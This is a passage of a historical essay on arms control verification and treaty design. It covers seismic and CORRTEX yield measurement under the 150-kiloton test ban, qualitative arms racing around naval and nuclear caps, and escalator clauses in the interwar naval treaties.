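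The odds for two or three tests assume that the errors are independent. An error in the bias correction would violate that assumption by pushing every Kazakh estimate in the same direction. According to the same study, that correction accounts for most of the uncertainty about large Soviet tests. If American analysts had subtracted too much, a series of oversized tests could have looked legal. But Soviet planners could have relied on the mistake only if they knew about it, and the analysts had chosen a correction that was more likely to be too small.

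A tester also could not easily hide a large explosion by setting it off in a cavity. By the study's scaling rule, a cavity must be more than 32 meters in radius to begin muffling a 150-kiloton explosion, and one that is too small can strengthen the signal. The largest stable cavity that engineers could reasonably build would fully muffle no more than about 10 kilotons.

Uncertainty in yield measurements can also make legal tests appear to exceed the limit. If a country conducts twenty tests at exactly 150 kilotons and its rival measures them to within a factor of 2, there is a 92% chance that at least one will appear to be 225 kilotons or more.

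Designers cannot predict yields exactly either. The documents sent to the Senate with the treaty in 1976 therefore recorded a joint understanding, nicknamed the "whoops" clause by officials, that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. Such breaches would still be a cause for concern, and either side could ask for consultations. The understanding gave no figure for "slight".

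This left open how large an estimate had to be to prove a violation. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested 180 to 190 kilotons, by analogy with police officers who ignore drivers slightly over the speed limit. That standard is too strict for measurements with a factor-of-2 uncertainty, because about 30% of tests at exactly 150 kilotons would measure 180 or more. It would suit a method accurate to a factor of 1.3, because about 9% of those tests would measure that high.

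### The charge of "likely" violations

The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American network for monitoring nuclear tests, began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons as soon as the limit took effect in 1976. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government firmly denied breaking the limit. In 1977 the center's scientific reviewers agreed unanimously that its yield formula needed a bias correction. According to van der Vink and Paine, they recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data indicated, because they wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. If the true bias was 0.4 magnitude units and the correction was 0.2, the center would have estimated a legal 150-kiloton test at about 270 kilotons.

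The government increased the correction several times over the next decade as evidence accumulated. The Reagan administration nevertheless told Congress repeatedly that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely" violation of the treaty. It had two main arguments:

- Several tests at Shagan River, part of the Kazakh site, had much higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons.
- The largest Kazakh tests became markedly bigger after the treaty's first two years, which suggested that the Soviet Union had at first tested up to the limit and then gone beyond it.

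Barker added that such violations could matter because most Soviet long-range missile warheads by then had yields of around 500 kilotons, and tests of 300 to 450 kilotons could help to develop them.

Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and his colleagues answered the first argument by recalculating the six largest Kazakh explosions of 1976 to 1986 from public data. They used a bias of 0.35 and, where they could, combined P waves with surface waves:

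| Date of test | Yield from P waves (kilotons) | With surface waves (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June 1979 | 152 | 149 |
| 14 September 1980 | 150 | no reading |
| 27 December 1981 | 176 | 161 |
| 4 July 1982 | 158 | no reading |
| 14 July 1984 | 140 | no reading |
| 27 October 1984 | 140 | no reading |

The P-wave estimates for the six tests average 153 kilotons. Selecting the largest estimates tends to select tests that random error has inflated, so an average this close to the limit is good evidence of compliance if the bias of 0.35 is right. With a bias of 0.2, the same tests would average about 235 kilotons, so the dispute depended heavily on 0.15 of a magnitude unit. Sykes and his colleagues had better grounds for 0.35 than the 1977 reviewers had for half that value, because 0.35 made the P waves consistent with the surface waves, while the reviewers had deliberately chosen a low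 figure.

Other evidence also pointed toward Soviet compliance. With a bias below 0.35, about 10 of the more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but so did about as many American tests measured the same way. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, studied the whole distribution of Soviet yields. Milo Nordyke, who led its treaty verification work, told the Senate in 1987 that the Soviet Union seemed to be observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. His testimony carries some weight because the laboratory had no institutional interest in a test ban.

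The increase in the size of Kazakh tests is harder to explain, but it could have had causes other than cheating. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that a similar increase had occurred in the two years before the treaty. The Soviet Union may also have moved its largest tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site. In July 1987 it invited American scientists to measure an explosion in Kazakhstan, which would also allow them to recalculate the yields of its past tests. The Soviet Union would have had good reason not to make this offer if it had been cheating there for years.

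In June 1988 William Burns, the director of the US arms control agency, told a House committee that the evidence of Soviet violations had grown stronger. When members asked why, he said the United States called violations likely because it could not verify Soviet compliance beyond a reasonable doubt. His answer treated a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of violation. In February 1990 the Bush administration softened the charge, saying only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. On balance, the data fit compliance better than repeated large violations, although they could not rule out a few tests slightly over 150 kilotons.

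### Measuring the shock wave with a cable

President Reagan wanted yields measured at the test site. The American method, CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments), uses an electrical cable that technicians lower into a second hole about ten meters from the explosive. When the device explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, starting at the point nearest the blast. Equipment on the surface sends pulses down the cable and times their return, which shows how much cable is left. A larger explosion produces a faster shock wave, so the rate at which the cable shortens indicates the yield.

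Analysts fit the measurements to a formula from Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory. It gives the radius R of the shock wave in meters, t milliseconds after an explosion of W kilotons:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t/W^(1/3))^0.475

After one millisecond, the shock wave from a 150-kiloton explosion has traveled about 15.1 meters, and the one from a 300-kiloton explosion about 17.1 meters. A test at the limit and one at twice the limit therefore differ by only two meters, and a one-meter error in the cable's position changes the yield estimate by roughly 50 kilotons, so surveyors have to map both holes precisely, hundreds of meters underground.

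The formula works only for certain rocks and for a short time, roughly 0.5 to 2.6 milliseconds for a yield of 150 kilotons. In Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, the average estimate was 110 kilotons when analysts used too long a stretch of the recording and 60 when they used the right one. In a small test in loose, dry ground, the formula gave only about 60% of the true yield. If the device sits at one end of its container, energy rushes to the other end, and van der Vink and Paine report that this can change the apparent yield three- or fourfold. A tester who controlled the container could exploit this effect unless the rules restricted the container's design.

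Based on four experiments in Nevada, the Reagan administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons, if the rock was similar to the rock in which Americans had tested. But seismic methods had also improved. Analysts could now combine P waves with Lg waves, which travel within the Earth's crust, and with the seismic moment, an estimate from surface waves of the force at the source. If n equally accurate methods have independent errors, combining them reduces an uncertainty factor of K to K^(1/√n), so three methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2 give a joint estimate accurate to a factor of about 1.5.

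| Method | Uncertainty factor |
|---|---|
| P waves alone, Nevada | 1.45 |
| Lg waves alone, Nevada | 1.74 |
| Seismic moment alone, Nevada | 2.13 |
| All three combined, Nevada | 1.33 |
| All three combined, Kazakhstan before calibration | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| All three combined, Kazakhstan after calibration | about 1.3 |
| CORRTEX, familiar rock and above 50 kilotons | 1.3 |

Calibration means recording explosions whose yields the analysts already know, so that they can measure the bias instead of estimating it. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would be no more accurate than calibrated seismology. It saw CORRTEX as a good way to calibrate the Soviet site, after which the Americans could leave. Administration witnesses told a House committee in June 1988 that the study was flawed. The committee asked them for technical evidence and received none, and its chairman took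 the unusual step of saying so in a foreword to the published hearing.

CORRTEX's one real advantage at the time was that American scientists could use the cable to measure a yield for themselves. The original treaty provided for each side to disclose the yields of two past tests in every geologically distinct part of its test sites, but it gave the other side no means of checking them. The disclosure also depended on ratification, which the United States withheld for years because its measurements were uncertain. As a result, it went without data that might have made them less uncertain. The two governments exchanged the information in June 1988.

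### The Joint Verification Experiment

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure one explosion at its main test site, using both the CORRTEX cable and seismometers. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured the American explosion in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The State Department said that the test conformed to the treaty, and the American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, said that its yield was clearly below 150 kilotons. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists had measured it at 140 kilotons, exactly as planned.

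If the test was legal, the cable had overestimated its yield, but by well under a factor of 1.3. The experiment showed that a reading of 160 kilotons was weak evidence of a violation, whichever method produced it. The United States had treated similar readings of Soviet tests more severely. The result does not prove that seismology was better, because one explosion is too few to rank two methods and TASS had good reason to publicize a figure that matched the American plan.

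The American government would not publish the yields of the Kazakh test or five earlier Soviet tests, even though Soviet officials reportedly had no objection. Outside scientists got a partial substitute in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the recent ones, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published figures. That supports the claim that seismology could match the cable, though the comparison covers only four explosions and relies on yields reported by the Soviet Union.

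### The 1990 protocol

The 1990 rules used both methods. For tests above 50 kilotons, the other side could use the cable and record the explosion at seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, inspectors could examine the rock.

The testing country declared the planned yield, so it could in principle have avoided both triggers by declaring a low one. Distant seismometers made this risky, because a test declared at 34 kilotons that was really 160 would be almost five times as large as stated, far outside the normal error of seismic estimates.

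The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously on 25 September 1990, and it took effect that December. The Soviet Union had conducted its last test seven weeks earlier, on 24 October at Novaya Zemlya, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet test under the rules their government had spent years demanding. The United States continued testing in Nevada until 1992.

### Who decides what is adequate

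Van der Vink and Paine argue that the dispute was only partly about measurement, and that opponents of a complete test ban exaggerated the uncertainty of seismology to keep attention on the 150-kiloton limit. CORRTEX suited this purpose because it needs a hole next to an announced explosion, so it cannot detect secret tests under a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some officials considered this limitation a virtue, because the more time the two sides spent on such techniques, the easier it would be to resist a complete ban.

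Decisions about seismic stations also support the argument. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations around the Kazakh test site. The next year, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan, although officials were complaining that seismologists had no data from Soviet territory.

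The official standard of accuracy also changed. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor of 2, reasoning that the Soviet Union could gain little from any cheating that such measurements would miss. The Reagan administration wanted a factor of 1.3. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that many people believed the administration had chosen this figure because CORRTEX could meet it. It would have been better to base the standard on how far above 150 kilotons a test had to be to give the Soviet Union a military advantage worth the risk of detection. People could reasonably disagree about that, depending on their view of Soviet intentions.

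Supporters of a complete ban made political choices too. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted to go straight to a complete ban, and his side feared that opponents would use a ratification vote to attach conditions that would block one. Van der Vink and Paine were not neutral either. Paine worked for the environmental group that had set up the Kazakh stations, and van der Vink for a university consortium that was building a larger network there. Their account explains well why the accusations lasted after the evidence had weakened. It is less convincing on how they began, since in 1976 the United States had never calibrated the Soviet site and its own monitoring center was reporting yields above the limit.

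### The treaty now

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty began a new five-year term in December 2025. If the United States or Russia carried out its recent threat to resume testing, the treaty would still ban explosions above 150 kilotons and let each side ask to measure the other's larger tests.

If testing resumed, the measurements made in Kazakhstan would be of limited help. That site closed in 1991, Russia's remaining test site is Novaya Zemlya, and a calibration is reliable only where the rock is similar. American analysts would again have to rely on a less certain correction until they had measured a few explosions at Novaya Zemlya. If the new tests were smaller than 35 kilotons, neither country would have a right under the 1990 rules to inspect them or measure them on site.

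## How competition moved to what the caps left free

A government that keeps to a cap can still put money and engineers into weapons the cap does not cover. In an influential account, *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which states build more of the weapons they already have, from qualitative races, in which they replace those weapons with new and better kinds. He argued that an agreement on numbers tends to "channel competition into qualitative areas", while an agreement that restricts innovation pushes states back towards numbers.

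Huntington welcomed the shift from numbers to quality. In a race of numbers, he argued, one side eventually pulls ahead, and the burden on the public grows until people want to end the race by negotiation or war. A new weapon gives both sides a fresh start, and rival laboratories working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. He also thought that qualitative races cost less. Britain's naval spending fell from £35.5 million in 1903–04 to £32.2 million in 1908–09, although its new battleship, the Dreadnought, had made older ones obsolete. That evidence is weak, because spending then rose to almost £50 million by 1913–14 as Britain and Germany built more ships of the new type.

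Huntington's argument does not fit the Washington treaty or the 150-kiloton cap very well. It implies that the treaty's tonnage totals, which limited numbers, should have produced rivalry in quality, and that the 150-kiloton cap, which restricted the testing of new designs, should have produced rivalry in numbers.

### Cruisers, destroyers and submarines

After 1922 the naval powers competed first by building more of the ship types whose total numbers were not capped. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, explains that Britain relied on cruisers and destroyers to fight submarines, so it refused to limit those ships once France insisted on a large submarine fleet. Between February 1922 and April 1930, the five treaty navies began building only two capital ships, both British, but 48 cruisers with guns of about 8 inches.

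| Navy | Heavy cruisers begun, 1922–30 | Heavy cruisers allowed from 1930 | Light cruiser tons allowed | Destroyer tons allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and dominions | 15 | 15 | 192,200 | 150,000 |
| Japan | 12 | 12 | 100,450 | 105,500 |
| United States | 10 | 18 | 143,500 | 150,000 |
| France | 6 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Italy | 5 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The treaty caused only some of this building. As Fanning notes, cruisers mattered more once navies could not build battleships. But the US Navy had commissioned no cruiser between 1908 and 1923 and needed new ones anyway. In 1920, before the conference met, its General Board was considering a plan for ten cruisers of 10,000 tons.

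The new cruisers also had a much smaller total displacement than the battleships the navies gave up. The 48 cruisers had a combined declared displacement of about 465,000 tons, while the fifteen unfinished American capital ships that Hughes offered to scrap in 1921 would have displaced 618,000 tons.

Navies differed widely in how they used their freedom to build smaller ships. France started building several dozen submarines. From 1926, Japan started building 24 large destroyers of the Fubuki type, each with six 5-inch guns and nine torpedo tubes. The United States still had more than 200 destroyers from the First World War and started no new ones until 1932.

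When the 1930 treaty capped these classes, it allowed Britain and Japan exactly as many heavy cruisers as each had begun since 1922. The treaty text, as NavWeaps gives it, also limited destroyers above 1,500 tons to 16% of each navy's destroyer tonnage. That would have allowed Japan about ten Fubuki-type ships. But a navy could keep any it had begun by 1 April 1930, and Japan had begun all 24.

The United States at first left most of its room under the new limits unused. Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, describes a May 1930 bill to build 240,100 tons of new ships, costing more than $500 million. Congress did not act on it, and President Herbert Hoover opposed a large program. Andrade concludes that Congress limited the American fleet more than the treaties did, and that it would probably never have paid for all the battleships planned in 1916. If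 so, part of the restraint usually credited to the Washington treaty would have happened without it.

The 1930 limits also exempted surface warships of up to 600 tons, so Japan designed a torpedo boat to fit the exemption. It carried half as many guns as a Fubuki-class destroyer on about a third of the displacement. One of these boats, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in March 1934, and most of its crew died. Japan then had to remove weapons from many of its other ships. The treaty exempted warships of up to 2,000 tons too, if they had no torpedoes, no more than four guns above 3 inches, and a top speed of no more than 20 knots. The United States built two gunboats that matched those figures exactly.

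### Aircraft and torpedoes

The treaties capped the tonnage of aircraft carriers but not the number or performance of their aircraft. The American carrier Yorktown, begun in 1934, displaced about 20,000 tons and carried around 90 aircraft. The British Illustrious, begun in 1937, displaced 23,000 tons and carried about 36, because its designers had put weight into an armored hangar and Britain did not then park aircraft permanently on deck.

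Better methods could also make an existing ship more powerful. After 1925 Captain Joseph Reeves raised the number of aircraft on the small experimental carrier Langley from about a dozen to around forty, with no change in the ship's tonnage. His crews kept aircraft on the flight deck and learned to launch and land them much faster.

The Washington treaty allowed conversions that gave the United States and Japan two large carriers each and sped up the growth of carrier fleets. The aircraft would have improved without the treaty, since engine makers and airlines were also paying for better engines and airframes.

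Japan's response was more clearly a result of the limits. Its navy partly made up for its smaller carrier allowance with long-range, land-based bombers. On 10 December 1941, these bombers sank the Prince of Wales, a new British battleship designed to the 35,000-ton limit, and the older battle cruiser Repulse. Japan lost three aircraft in the attack. It had also built submarine tenders, which were exempt from the tonnage totals, with hulls suited to conversion, and it turned three of them into carriers between 1940 and 1942.

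The 1930 treaty didn't limit the size or range of torpedoes either. Japanese planners wanted to weaken the larger American fleet with night torpedo attacks before the main battle. Ordinary torpedoes burned their fuel in compressed air, which is mostly nitrogen, a gas that doesn't support combustion. Japan's Type 93, which entered service in the mid-1930s, used almost pure oxygen instead. It could travel about 20 km at nearly 50 knots, or 40 km at a slower setting, and left little visible wake. The main American destroyer torpedo ran about 5.5 km at 45 knots.

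In November 1942, off Guadalcanal, eight Japanese destroyers used these torpedoes to sink one American heavy cruiser and cripple three more, while losing one destroyer. All four cruisers had been begun under the Washington treaty's limits.

The unequal ratio gave Japan a strong reason to develop such a weapon, though probably not the only one. Its navy had favored torpedoes since the war with Russia in 1904–05, and its engineers resumed work on oxygen propulsion in the late 1920s partly because they heard that Britain was using it. This case fits Huntington's argument best, because a navy that could not match its rival in battleships looked for a better weapon. He had observed the same tendency in France, which had a smaller fleet than Britain in the 1850s but led it in building steam and ironclad warships.

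### Large warheads tested at small yields

The 150-kiloton cap applied to test explosions, so a designer could develop a larger warhead without setting it off at full power. In *A Low-Threshold Nuclear Test Ban*, von Hippel, Feiveson and Paine (1987) use public information to explain why this works. A modern strategic warhead has two stages. In the primary, chemical explosives compress a few kilograms of plutonium or uranium until a fission chain reaction starts. X-rays from the primary then compress and ignite the secondary, which holds thermonuclear fuel and supplies most of the yield.

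The primary is the harder part to get right. Designers usually boost it with a few grams of deuterium and tritium gas, two forms of hydrogen that fuse at about 100 million degrees and release neutrons that speed up the fission. Von Hippel and colleagues estimate that the core must release about 0.4 kilotons before boosting begins, so a useful boosted primary yields at least about 1 kiloton. A primary needs to yield about 10 kilotons to set off a powerful secondary efficiently. Designers could therefore test a primary at full power far below the cap.

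They could then test the whole weapon with a weakened secondary, for example by removing some of the fuel or replacing uranium with a material that does not fission. They used instruments to check whether the secondary ignited as predicted, and computer models to extend the result to the full design. The method was older than the treaty. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*, American analysts judged that the largest Soviet test, in 1961, was a reduced version of a 100-megaton bomb.

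American tests in 1980–84 clustered at 5 to 15 kilotons, probably because many were tests of primaries, and again at higher yields under the cap. The United States meanwhile fielded several weapons well above 150 kilotons. Their approximate yields, by public estimates, were:

- B83 bomb, 1983: 1,200 kilotons
- W87 warhead for the MX missile, 1986: 300 kilotons
- W88 warhead for the Trident II missile, 1990: 475 kilotons

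Engineers developed the W88 in the 1980s, so they could not have tested the complete weapon at full yield without breaking the cap, though they could draw on parts and data from larger tests before 1976. The W78, a warhead of about 335 kilotons fielded in 1979, is weaker evidence because its development overlapped with the rush to finish large tests before the cap took effect. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the test treaties had not prevented the development of new types of warheads and bombs.

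The cap did prevent designers from testing large weapons at full power. The Arms Control Association describes it as blocking tests of new or existing weapons beyond a fraction of a megaton. Designers were therefore less certain about any large secondary that differed much from one they had already tested.

In public, though, American designers objected mainly to much lower limits. Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, wrote in 1977 that tests below "five or ten kilotons" could do little to improve the country's strategic position. In 1985 his colleague C. Paul Robinson listed weapons that a complete test ban would keep the laboratory from proving, including warheads that burrow to destroy underground targets and others that disable electronics with microwaves. He evidently thought the laboratory could develop them under the 150-kiloton cap, which was already in force.

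The National Academies report that some critics thought the cap restricted American testing for no good purpose, while some supporters of a complete ban called it so high that it was meaningless. The warheads fielded in the 1980s support the second view more than the first. But "meaningless" is too strong, because the Soviet weapons ministry had wanted to keep testing above a megaton.

### Accuracy and multiple warheads

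Military planners also had less need for large yields as accuracy improved. By public estimates, the American Titan II missile of the 1960s had a yield of 9,000 kilotons and typically missed by roughly 1.3 km, while an MX warhead had a yield of 300 kilotons and typically missed by about 100 meters. In the standard approximation for the probability of destroying a silo, the exponent was about 17 times as large for the MX warhead, even though its yield was one-thirtieth of the Titan II's.

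Several small warheads can also replace one large one against a city. Blast area grows more slowly than yield, so eight 150-kiloton warheads devastate twice the area of a single 1,200-kiloton warhead if their blast areas do not overlap. Each extra warhead needs its own primary and heat shield, so dividing a missile's payload this way involves some loss.

The cap caused neither change. The United States had deployed missiles with three separately aimed warheads in 1970, four years before the treaty, and its engineers were already working on better guidance. A different agreement, made in 1972, probably made multiple warheads more valuable, because it froze the two governments' numbers of missile launchers for five years but did not limit the warheads on each missile.

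The test cap also did not produce the race to build more weapons that would follow from Huntington's argument. The Soviet stockpile roughly doubled between 1975 and 1986, but the American one shrank. A likely reason is that the cap restricted innovation too little to make either side return to competing on the number of weapons.

### When a cap restrains the whole

A cap works best when it blocks a step that designers cannot avoid. The 150-kiloton limit was far above the yields needed to test boosting and the primary, so work on new warheads continued. Von Hippel and colleagues argued that a strict 1-kiloton limit would prevent new types of weapon above a few kilotons, though they accepted that designers could still work on exotic weapons below a kiloton. Even one test a year at 10 kilotons would allow only slow progress towards weapons of perhaps 30 kilotons, because a modestly improved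 warhead typically took about ten tests to certify.

A cap's effect also depends on how well the alternatives can replace what it limits. No number of cruisers could do everything a battleship did, so the Washington treaty reduced naval building even though cruiser building grew. But better guidance let a smaller warhead do a larger one's job against a silo. A cap also becomes less effective when the alternatives keep improving for reasons unrelated to it, as aircraft and guidance did, and as algorithms could under a cap on training compute.

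Whether a government builds more of the weapons a cap leaves free depends on its motives and its budget. Japan had accepted a lower ratio under the interwar naval treaties and expected to fight a larger fleet, so it spent heavily on torpedoes and land-based bombers. The United States, under the same treaties, went ten years without starting to build a destroyer.

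## Escalator clauses, renegotiation and withdrawal in the naval treaties

The limits in the 1922 Washington treaty were meant to last almost fifteen years, during which technology would change and countries outside the treaty could build what they liked. A party at peace could exceed its limits only if the others agreed. The two London treaties included what became known as escalator clauses, which let a single government raise a limit after giving notice.

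### Changing or leaving the 1922 treaty

According to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States, a party to the treaty could call a conference if it thought that changed circumstances had materially affected its naval security. The conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement. After the treaty had been in force for eight years, the United States also had to arrange a conference to consider whether technical and scientific developments called for changes. That conference was due after August 1931, but the powers met early to discuss changes, in London in 1930.

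A party at war could suspend most of its obligations until the fighting ended if it considered that the war affected its naval defense and notified the other parties. If the other parties could not then agree on temporary changes, each of them could suspend its obligations too. Even in wartime, no party could take over a warship that its shipyards were building for another country, as Britain had done with two Turkish battleships in August 1914.

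Any party could end the Washington Naval Treaty for all five by giving two years' notice, but the treaty would last at least until the end of 1936. The parties had to meet within a year of the notice. A government that wanted one more battleship than its total allowed therefore had to persuade the other four or end the treaty.

### The escalator of 1930

The 1930 caps on smaller warships bound only the United States, Britain and Japan, so France and Italy could still build as many as they liked. Under Article 21 of the treaty (text on NavWeaps), if one of the three judged that new construction by a power not bound by the caps had materially affected its security, it could exceed its own caps after telling the other two how much it would add, in which categories and why. It did not need their consent, and the article set no waiting period or maximum. The other two could then each make a proportionate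 increase in the same categories.

American officials disagreed about what this allowed. Charles Adams, the navy secretary, thought the United States could answer an increase in another country's light cruisers by building heavy ones. Admiral William Pratt and Senator David Reed thought it could not, and nobody settled the question.

### Japan's notice

Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty, two days before the deadline for ending it in 1936. The one-sentence notice, which *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935) reprints, gives no reasons, since the treaty required none. The ambassador, Hirosi Saito, gave Japan's reasons in an accompanying message (Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Japan wanted to end the system of ratios, and to abolish "aggressive" warships or limit them as far as possible. It had asked the other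 powers to give notice jointly, but all had refused.

Koki Hirota, the foreign minister, had told an American diplomat in September that Japan had no intention of building a navy equal to Britain's or America's. A US State Department telegram records that he hoped for limits on the size of new ships and a freeze on total tonnage from January 1937. Hirota may have meant it, but that autumn the navy's designers began studying a battleship with 18-inch guns. Japan could not build such a ship during the two years of notice, but it could still design one.

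Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State*, replied for the United States that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure without equal armaments. The argument continued at the London conference that opened in December 1935, where Japan proposed a common upper limit, a single total that no navy could exceed. Japan hoped to set the limit so low that even it would have to scrap ships, and it offered small adjustments for countries with special needs.

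Norman Davis, who led the American delegation, rejected Japan's plan for equal navies on 15 January 1936 (*The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*). He argued that a country's defense also depended on distance, bases, coastlines and its army and air force, so equal navies would give a well-placed country far more than it needed to defend itself. He was right that an equal Japanese fleet would have dominated the western Pacific. But his own proposal to cut every fleet by the same proportion would have preserved the ratio that Japan objected to. Japan left the conference, and its spokesman blamed the "adamant opposition" of the other delegates (Papers Past, *Japan Withdraws*).

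Because the treaty ended as a whole, its freeze on Pacific fortifications ended too. Britain asked to renew the freeze separately and change it so that governments could modernize existing fortifications. The United States declined in September 1936 (US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*).

### A ratio for Germany

Britain's 1935 agreement with Germany had no end date. It limited the German fleet to 35% of British tonnage, so Germany could add 35 tons for every 100 that Britain added, without renegotiation. Germany accepted this ratio whatever other countries built, but it could ask Britain to review the situation if exceptional building elsewhere upset the general balance.

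The Anglo-German Naval Agreement had a separate escalator clause for submarines. Germany claimed the right to as much submarine tonnage as Britain but promised to stay at 45% of Britain's total unless it decided that circumstances required more, in which case it would give notice and discuss the matter. It claimed the full 100% in December 1938. In April 1939 Hitler renounced the whole agreement, which had no exit clause and which both governments had called permanent. Japan, by contrast, had followed the Washington treaty's withdrawal rules, which gave the other navies two years' warning.

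### Old destroyers and submarines in 1936

By 1936 Britain wanted to keep more destroyers than the 1930 treaty allowed. Britain and its dominions expected to have 117 destroyers within the 150,000-ton limit at the end of the year, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1936). Forty-three of them would be more than twelve years old. Britain hoped to keep another 37 that were also past that age, totaling about 40,000 tons. It tried to negotiate an agreement, but the United States reportedly held that the escalator clause was the only way to exceed the limit (Evening Star's *Naval Strength* (1936)).

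Britain announced on 15 July that it would use the escalator clause. *Old Naval Vessels* (Horowhenua Chronicle, 1936), a New Zealand newspaper report, describes the American and Japanese replies. The United States said it would "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 tons of its own old destroyers. Japan's destroyer limit was 105,500 tons, so a proportionate increase came to about 28,000 tons. Japan had only 11,059 tons of surplus old destroyers, so it proposed to make up most of the difference with 15,598 tons of submarines.

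The United States objected to Japan's plan to keep old submarines because Article 21 allowed a proportionate increase only in the category that the first country had named. Claude Swanson, the American navy secretary, said the plan would violate the treaty (Southland Times' *Japan’s Naval Plans* (1936)), but a British Foreign Office official told the American ambassador that its practical consequences did not look very alarming (Bingham, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham) to the Secretary of State*).

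The Americans suggested that Japan itself invoke the clause for submarines. They were prepared to accept Japan as the "sole judge" of whether its security required the extra tonnage, as long as it used Article 21 (Turner and Dooman, *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*). Japan invoked the clause on 28 December, according to the Evening Post's *Escalator Clause* (1936).

That month Britain also used the clause to keep five old light cruisers. It promised to limit their peacetime service to five years and to rearm them as anti-aircraft ships (Papers Past's *Britain to Retain Five Cruisers*). In response, Japan kept the Tsushima, an old 3,120-ton cruiser, as Saito told the Americans.

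| Navy | Destroyer limit (tons) | Extra destroyers kept | Submarine limit (tons) | Extra submarines kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and dominions | 150,000 | 40,000 | 52,700 | none |
| United States | 150,000 | 40,000 | 52,700 | none |
| Japan | 105,500 | 11,059 | 52,700 | 15,598 |

The diplomatic papers listed in the US State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage* indicate that at least one country used the 1930 clause, though some accounts say none did.

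The three governments also applied the clause more broadly than its terms allowed. It was supposed to apply when an outside power's new construction had affected a party's security. When Samuel Hoare, the British navy minister, told Parliament about the cruisers, he cited only the "deterioration of the general international situation" (Hansard (1936)). Japan cited the requirements of national defense. Neither statement mentioned any foreign ship, yet the other governments accepted both.

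They had little reason to resist, because the treaty's totals expired on 31 December 1936, the same day each navy was required to be within them. Without the clause, Britain would have had to either scrap 37 destroyers to meet a limit that was about to expire or break the treaty. Three years later, when German submarines were attacking its shipping, Britain was badly short of escort ships.

### The gun limit that depended on Japan

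The 1936 treaty lowered the maximum gun caliber for battleships from 16 inches to 14. But according to the treaty text on NavWeaps, the maximum would return to 16 inches if any party to the Washington treaty had not agreed to the 14-inch limit by the time the new treaty took effect, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest.

According to Hull's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, Britain planned in early 1937 to tell Japan that Japan was the only major naval power still opposing the 14-inch gun limit. Britain would also ask it to do nothing that might cause others to use the escalator clause and so bring down "the whole Treaty system". Japan declined the limit on 27 March, five days before the deadline (Hansard (1937)). When a member of Parliament suggested that the treaty was now worth practically nothing, Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, disagreed.

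Britain ended up with smaller guns than the United States because it committed to a design early. It started two battleships with 14-inch guns on 1 January 1937, the first day the treaties allowed, and three more of the same class later that year. The United States had prepared a design that could take either twelve 14-inch guns or nine 16-inch ones, and it switched to the larger guns that summer. A 16-inch shell weighs about 50 percent more than a 14-inch one. A conditional limit is least harmful to a party that can delay its decision until the condition is settled.

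### Notice, reasons and three months of talks

Article 25 of the 1936 treaty let any party depart from the limits, as far as its own security required, if a country outside the treaty authorized, built or acquired an oversized ship. The party first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, then consult them on keeping the departure small. Three months after the first notice, every party could exceed the limits unless the parties had agreed otherwise.

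Article 26 covered other changes of circumstances. It required the same notice, reasons and three months of talks, but allowed a party to change only its building program for the current year. A party could not invoke it merely because another party was building many ships within the limits. Under a separate clause, a government that felt threatened by foreign cruisers could notify the others and build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons instead of 8,000.

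Matthew Wright, writing for Navy General Board, describes the escalator clause as a hedge for the democracies when they could not prove that a rival was cheating. The hedge was only partial, because Article 25 applied to countries outside the treaty and a party had no equivalent remedy if it suspected another party of building an oversized ship.

The treaty also had no clause for early withdrawal, though a party could suspend its obligations in wartime. The parties planned a conference in 1941, partly to see whether they could make battleships smaller and cheaper. Davis told the Senate in May 1936, in testimony reproduced by ibiblio, that every naval power at the conference other than Britain and the United States had refused to continue the ratios and the limits on total tonnage. Article 29 states that none of the treaty's provisions is a precedent for any future treaty, so the two governments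 were free to ask for both again. This probably made it easier for them to accept a treaty without limits on total tonnage.

### The query to Japan in 1938

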